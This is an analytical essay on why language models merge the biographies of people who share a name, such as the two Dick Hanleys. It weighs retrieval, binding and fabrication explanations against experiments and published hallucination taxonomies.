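Blocking a name is easy for the operator, but it denies users an answer and affects people who take no part in the conversation. Another Brian Hood who was running for a local council or looking for work would be missing from ChatGPT's replies because of a dispute he had nothing to do with, and he might never learn why. Merging two people's biographies also mostly harms outsiders, since Jeffery Battle didn't write the request that produced the false claim of his conviction. A company that considers only its users'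 convenience will therefore tend to spend too little on remedies that need more computation and to favor blocking more than it should.

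## Retrieval error or fabrication

Choosing among these remedies requires a view of what went wrong. A merged biography could count as a retrieval error or a fabrication, but "retrieval error" can mean several things.

### Three kinds of retrieval error

- In a search error, the search step fetches a page about the wrong person. For example, a user asks about Abe Lincoln the trombonist and the program returns the president's page.
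- In a recall error, a model answering from its weights produces facts about the wrong person. A user asks about an accountant called Michael Jordan and gets the basketball player's life.
- In a binding error, the model has the right material but attaches part of it to the wrong entity. Llama-2-13b-chat had passages about both Dick Hanleys, with titles that told them apart, and still gave the swimmer the coach's death.

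A merger requires a switch partway through, so that some facts come from one person and some from another. A search error alone does not cause this. If every page concerns the president, the answer will consistently describe the president, who is the wrong referent. The same happens if everything the model recalls concerns one man.

Experiments differ in which of these errors they can reveal.

| Setting | Search error | Recall error | Binding error |
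|---|---|---|---|
| Search programs tested alone (AmbER sets) | Visible | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |
| Correct passages supplied (AmbigDocs) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Visible |
| Passages found by a search for a shared name (AmbigBio) | Undefined, because the request means nobody in particular | Hard to rule out | Visible if the passages cover several people |
| Name alone, no documents | Cannot occur | Looks the same as a binding error | Looks the same as a recall error |
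| Name with a description, no documents (GPTKB 2.0) | Cannot occur | A wrong fact is visible, but its cause is not | A wrong fact is visible, but its cause is not |
| Search products in public use | Hidden without the company's logs | Hidden without the logs | A merger is visible, but its cause is not |

AmbigDocs gives the clearest evidence. Lee and colleagues supplied the passages directly, without a search step, and the models took most of their words from those passages, so the mergers in that experiment are very probably binding errors.

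When a model writes without source documents, it is hard to tell recall errors from binding errors, and the distinction may not even apply. If the model stores the attributes of both Dick Hanleys in one representation of the name, it has no separate records to confuse. If it stores them separately, it could take a single fact from the wrong record, and the text would look the same.

### The argument for retrieval error

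The argument that a merged biography is a retrieval error has three premises.

1. Every fact in the biography was in the supplied documents or stored in the model's weights.
2. The model attributes each fact to the right person once the request contains a fuller name.
3. If a model has the facts and can attribute them correctly when asked more precisely, the fault lies in selecting or binding them.

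Chiang and Lee provide the best evidence for the first premise. The two human scores for each model divide its facts into three groups.

| Model | On the matched person's page (%) | Only elsewhere in Wikipedia (%) | Nowhere in Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 92.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 78.4 | 16.4 | 5.2 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 83.2 | 8.7 | 8.1 |

For ChatGPT and Llama, about three-quarters of the facts missing from the matched person's page had support elsewhere, compared with about half for Tulu. Most of these facts were therefore misplaced, but others were invented or garbled, and in Tulu's biographies those were nearly as common as the misplaced ones.

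The premise is much harder to establish for a model working without documents, because a correct birth year might be a stored fact or a lucky guess. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model knows a given fact. However, a detail as specific as attendance at Clapham Grammar School is unlikely to be a guess. Some developers also publish their training text. Zhang and colleagues chose the OLMo model for one of their tests of knowledge overshadowing because they could count how often conditions appeared together in its training data. The same kind of search could show whether the training text mentions each of the namesakes combined in a merged biography.

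Another objection, this one to the second premise, is that a fuller name gives the model extra help. Kim and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether a model knows the answer to a question. They rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, but add no hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. The test excludes "Dick Hanley, the swimmer" because the description is a hint. It also excludes "When did Dick Hanley die?" because that question has no single right answer.

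But the premise only requires that the model has the facts, and a hint is harmless if it doesn't give them away. The word "swimmer" makes an Olympic medal easier to guess but says almost nothing about a birthday. Kim and colleagues measure this kind of help as

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

where Q is the original question, V is the new version and P is the probability of the right answer A. For their rephrasings, ΔI was close to zero. A fair test with fuller names would therefore count only facts for which the description adds little, much as Li and Shi refused to credit facts that followed from the context they had given. GPT-5.1 listed mostly accurate facts when Hu and colleagues added a description to each name, which supports the premise for people and things the model knows well. Li and Shi's results for mathematics medallists suggest that it often fails for people who are little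 known.

The third premise infers the kind of error from its cause. If a clerk misreads a file and writes to congratulate one customer on another's retirement, the letter still describes a retirement that never happened. Similarly, someone who calls a merged biography a fabrication can accept every fact about how it arose and reply that the text contains something new.

### The argument for fabrication

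The argument for fabrication also has three premises.

1. A merged biography presents one individual who has all the properties listed.
2. No such individual exists, and no source describes one.
3. Presenting something that no source contains is fabrication.

Volokh takes this view of the Battle case in his post on The Volokh Conspiracy. He considers the material about each man accurate but describes the connection between them as "made up out of whole cloth".

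A little logic makes the invented part precise. Let H(x) mean that x is called Dick Hanley, B(x) that x was born in 1936 and D(x) that x died in 1970. Wikipedia supports

∃x (H(x) ∧ B(x)) and ∃y (H(y) ∧ D(y))

which says that some Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and that some Dick Hanley died in 1970. A reader of the paragraph learns

∃x (H(x) ∧ B(x) ∧ D(x))

which says that one Dick Hanley did both. This follows only if x and y are the same man, and no page contains that claim.

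The first premise can be defended even though the model never wrote "these are the same man", because readers will take its adjacent sentences to describe one man. A writer who relied on that to mislead people could hardly plead that each sentence was true. If models assert nothing at all, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, the premise can be restated in terms of what readers will believe.

Together, the second and third premises wrongly imply that every useful summary of several documents is a fabrication. Suppose one page gives the swimmer's birth, another gives his medal, and a model correctly puts both in a single paragraph. That paragraph would be a fabrication because neither page contains the combined claim. The obvious fix is to count a claim as fabricated only if it neither appears in the sources nor follows from them. The correct summary is then acceptable, because both pages identify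 the same swimmer. The Hanley paragraph is still a fabrication, since the page titles distinguish the two men and the coach's page gives his birth year as 1894.

The repaired premise is still too broad, because it would count almost any factual mistake as fabrication. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" doesn't appear in a reliable source or follow from one, but most researchers would call it a wrong answer about a real tower and reserve "fabrication" for something like an invented book. Anyone who calls merged biographies fabrications needs to explain why falsely claiming that two men are one is more like inventing a book than like putting a tower in the wrong city.

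The best reason to call this conflation fabrication is that the merged text contains new linking words. "Went on to" in the John Hemming biography, "and again" in the reply about Senator Grundy and "However" in Bing's paragraph about Battle each imply a connection that neither person's page could support. These are only three examples, though, and neither Chiang and Lee nor Lee and colleagues count how many merged texts contain such words. The Hanley paragraph would mislead readers just as badly without any.

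### Three hard cases

The accountant named Michael Jordan is a difficult case for the retrieval argument. If the training text never mentions him, using a fuller name in the prompt cannot elicit his birth date. When the model gives him the basketball player's date of birth, it recalls a real fact but has no correct date for the accountant to recall. The argument's second premise is therefore false here, and calling the error a failure to select the right fact would be misleading. "Fabrication" better describes what the model says about the accountant, since it should have declined to answer. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the error would be a confabulation if the model confidently gave a wrong date under every wording. If the model admitted uncertainty under at least one wording and never gave the right date, they would not count the error as a hallucination.

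The Hemming biography combines real facts about three men with invented links between them. Retrieval error accounts for the school and the degree, and fabrication accounts for "went on to" and "before". The links look like a consequence of the binding error, since attributing each fact to the right man would remove any reason for them. A model that already attributes the school to the explorer will naturally describe him as going on to study there. Deleting the linking words would still leave a biography that describes three men as one.

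When a source has already merged two people, as the local-history website did, neither argument works. The model attributed every fact as the page did and added nothing. Whether it should have flagged the mistake depends on what else was in its input. If another page gave the two men different birthplaces, a careful writer would have mentioned the conflict.

### Binding errors as a class of their own

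These cases suggest treating a wrong pairing of real facts and real people as a third kind of error, separate from retrieval error and fabrication. Similarly, if a bank clerk credits a genuine payment to the wrong customer's account, nobody would call the payment forged. An audit that checked only whether each payment had arrived would miss the mistake, just as a program that checks facts separately can give a score of 100 per cent to a biography that mixes up two people. To find the mistake, the auditor has to compare each payment with the account it reached.

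The formal account of knowledge overshadowing has the same structure. If the training text contains only the true statements AB → C and AD → E, the error Zhang and colleagues measure is AD → C. For example, A could be the name Dick Hanley, B the coach, C the coach's death in 1970 and D the swimmer, so the error would be to say that the swimmer died in 1970. Every part of the false statement appeared in training, but not in that combination.

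People make a similar error in the Moses illusion, from which Kim and colleagues take the term "semantic illusion". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. They have the right fact but fail to check it against the name in the question. The parallel is loose because the name in that question is wrong, whereas "Dick Hanley" is the correct name of both men.

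This label covers errors with different causes. A merged biography written without documents could come from imprecise recall of two people, and one written from supplied passages could come from copying errors. In both cases, though, a reader can observe the wrong pairing, and the same check detects it. A more serious difficulty also affects the definition of conflation. Giving Albert Einstein a wrong birthplace also pairs a real person with a real town, so the class needs the same requirement of a link to a particular other entity.

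For mergers written from supplied passages, the evidence favors a binding error. The facts are mostly real, the passages paired them with the right people, and the models could handle each passage alone. For closed-book mergers, the evidence doesn't distinguish a recall error from a binding error, and for people the model barely knows, it doesn't rule out invention.

### Where published classifications put the error

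Several research groups have sorted hallucinations into types, though not with namesakes in mind. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) uses six types.

- An entity error becomes true when one name, place or date in the sentence changes.
- A sentence error contradicts the evidence as a whole, so no small change can repair it.
- An invented statement concerns something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up book called *The Messi Diaries*.
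- An unverifiable statement has no evidence for or against it.

None of the six types is for mergers, so annotators could label the Hanley paragraph in different ways. An annotator who checks "Dick Hanley died in 1970" alone will find support for it and mark no error. One who takes the paragraph to be about the swimmer will mark the sentence as false. In 2018 this would have been a sentence error, because the swimmer was alive and no other year would have made it true. He died in 2022, so changing the year now corrects the sentence, which makes it an entity error. An annotator who thinks the man described never existed could mark the whole paragraph as invented.

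Even on ordinary errors, Mishra and colleagues' annotators agreed on the exact type only 60 per cent of the time. They marked 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, and classed 48 per cent of the errors as entity errors and 14 per cent as invented. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reuses much of this scheme. Under its instructions, annotators mark text as invented if it includes "concepts, entities, or events that do not exist", which does not settle the question about Hanley.

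*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides factual errors mainly into contradictions, which conflict with known facts, and fabrications, which cannot be verified. In one example of contradiction, which closely resembles a merger, a model credits Thomas Edison with the light bulb and also with developing the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's work. The survey classes the telephone claim as an entity error. Its example of fabrication is a claim about the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The survey puts answers that conflict with supplied documents in a separate category, so the same merged paragraph would change category depending on whether the model had been given documents.

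The closest match is in *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations. One of its eleven categories, factual inference error, includes "confusion between time periods, individuals, or events" and is classed as a contradiction. Factual recall errors, invented entities and invented claims about real entities each have their own category. *HAD* thus separates mixing up two people from both recalling a fact wrongly and making one up, although confusions and recall errors can produce identical sentences.

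Xu and colleagues' detector was poor at telling factual inference errors from factual recall errors. On a test set of 2,248 texts, half of them correct, its accuracy across all categories was 83 per cent, but its F1 score was only 27 out of 100 for inference errors and 36 for recall errors. It often labelled both as correct text, which the researchers blame mainly on the model's limited background knowledge. GPT-4o had inserted the errors into correct answers, so the scores may not apply to mistakes that models make by themselves. The inference category also covers wrong causes and missing details, so the score for confusing two people could be higher or lower than 27.

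Two other classifications include "amalgamated hallucination", Zhang and colleagues' term for false statements that mix true ones. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) defines it as merging unrelated information into one response, and lists fabricated information separately. Its example is advice to apply insulin to the skin to treat both an infection and blood glucose, which combines insulin therapy with the use of an antibiotic ointment. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restricts the term to facts or conditions that appear in one prompt. Read literally, this excludes a closed-book biography written from a name alone. Cossio also puts ChatGPT's false accusation against an Australian mayor under ethical violations, so the taxonomy could classify a defamatory merger by its consequences instead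 of its form.

| Classification | Best fit for a merged biography | Counted as fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Entity error, or conflict with the supplied documents | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | Entity error or sentence error | Not usually |
| *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* | Amalgamated hallucination | No |
| Cossio | Amalgamated hallucination, or ethical violation if defamatory | No |
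| Xu and colleagues | Factual inference error | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion or confabulation, depending on the test | Depends on the test |

The classifications mostly agree that a merger is not a fabrication, but they disagree about what it is. Their agreement is weaker than it looks because most of these placements extend a definition to a case its writers didn't discuss. Only Xu and colleagues explicitly mention confusing individuals. Researchers also use "fabrication" loosely. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of researchers preferred it as a replacement for "hallucination" in general, which would make every merger a fabrication by definition.

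### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about the results of asking for the biography again, with or without a fuller name, or of examining the model's internals.

| Test | Wrong record recalled | Details invented | Real facts bound wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller name in the request | Errors mostly disappear | Errors continue | Errors become rarer, but can continue if the input still covers both people |
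| Same request many times | The same namesake's facts return | Details vary and match nobody | The same real facts return in different combinations |
| Measurements inside the model | The model represents the wrong person | No stored or supplied fact accounts for the detail | The model separates the two people but draws a fact from the wrong one |

Researchers have run parts of the test with fuller names. In addition to the GPTKB 2.0 results, GPT-5.2 chose correctly between similar entities about nine times in ten when each question included a distinguishing detail. These results fit recall and binding errors better than invention, at least for well-documented entities. However, researchers did not compare the same model's biographies with and without the added detail, so the results can't show how many mergers a fuller name would prevent.

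Repeated requests would help distinguish invention from faulty binding, because the errors should vary differently. If a model wrote 100 biographies of Dick Hanley and gave death years of 1958, 1970, 1983 and 1991, most of those years would be inventions. If the biographies contained only real dates but paired them differently, some giving 1936 to 1970 and others 1894 to 1970, the fault would be in binding. Chiang and Lee collected one randomly sampled text for each name and prompt, and Lee and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, so neither experiment can show this variation. The Munich publishers' case hints at it, since a later overview warned against confusing the two businesses.

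Kim and colleagues ran a large repetition test on ordinary questions, using 30 rephrasings of each question with several instructions and five settings for word choice. The labels settled after about ten rephrasings, and between 18 and 24 per cent of apparent confabulations were relabelled as semantic illusions as they added more. The Llama model produced identical text under different settings only 34 per cent of the time, but the labels agreed 85 per cent of the time.

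Their results also show that one failed attempt proves little. Among questions that a model could answer under some wording, the median share of rephrasings that worked was only 17 per cent for Google's Gemma and 13 per cent for Llama. So if a model gives the wrong death date for "Dick Hanley, the swimmer" once, or even five times, it may still have the right one stored. Anyone repeating the experiment with namesakes should use a full description in every version, so that each question has one right answer. Even if the same wrong date came back every time, it might belong to a namesake or be a guess that the model repeats, so it would also have to be traced to a source.

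This distinction also affects how well remedies work. Across 14 published methods, Kim and colleagues found that attempts to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they reviewed, 15 per cent concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of those had never checked whether rephrasing would be enough.

Measurements inside models have so far covered only parts of the question. In one study, Llama-2 7B largely separated mentions of similar entities as it read. A binding error requires this separation, but a recall error could also follow it. Kim and colleagues found that signals inside a model were more informative than its output for detecting confabulations, which could help identify biographies of people the model doesn't know. Neither study traced a misplaced fact from the namesake it belonged to into the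 finished text.

A simpler experiment, which needs no access to the model's internals, would be to take the five passages about Dick Hanley, remove those about the coach, and ask a model for the biography many times. If 1970 disappeared and the model gave no death date, the error would have come from the passages about the coach, with the model attributing the coach's death to the wrong man. If it wrote 1985 or 2004 instead, the model would be following a birth with a death out of habit, whether or not the passages contained a death date, and would have used the coach's only because it was available. The questions in AmbigDocs can't test this, because every passage contains an answer.
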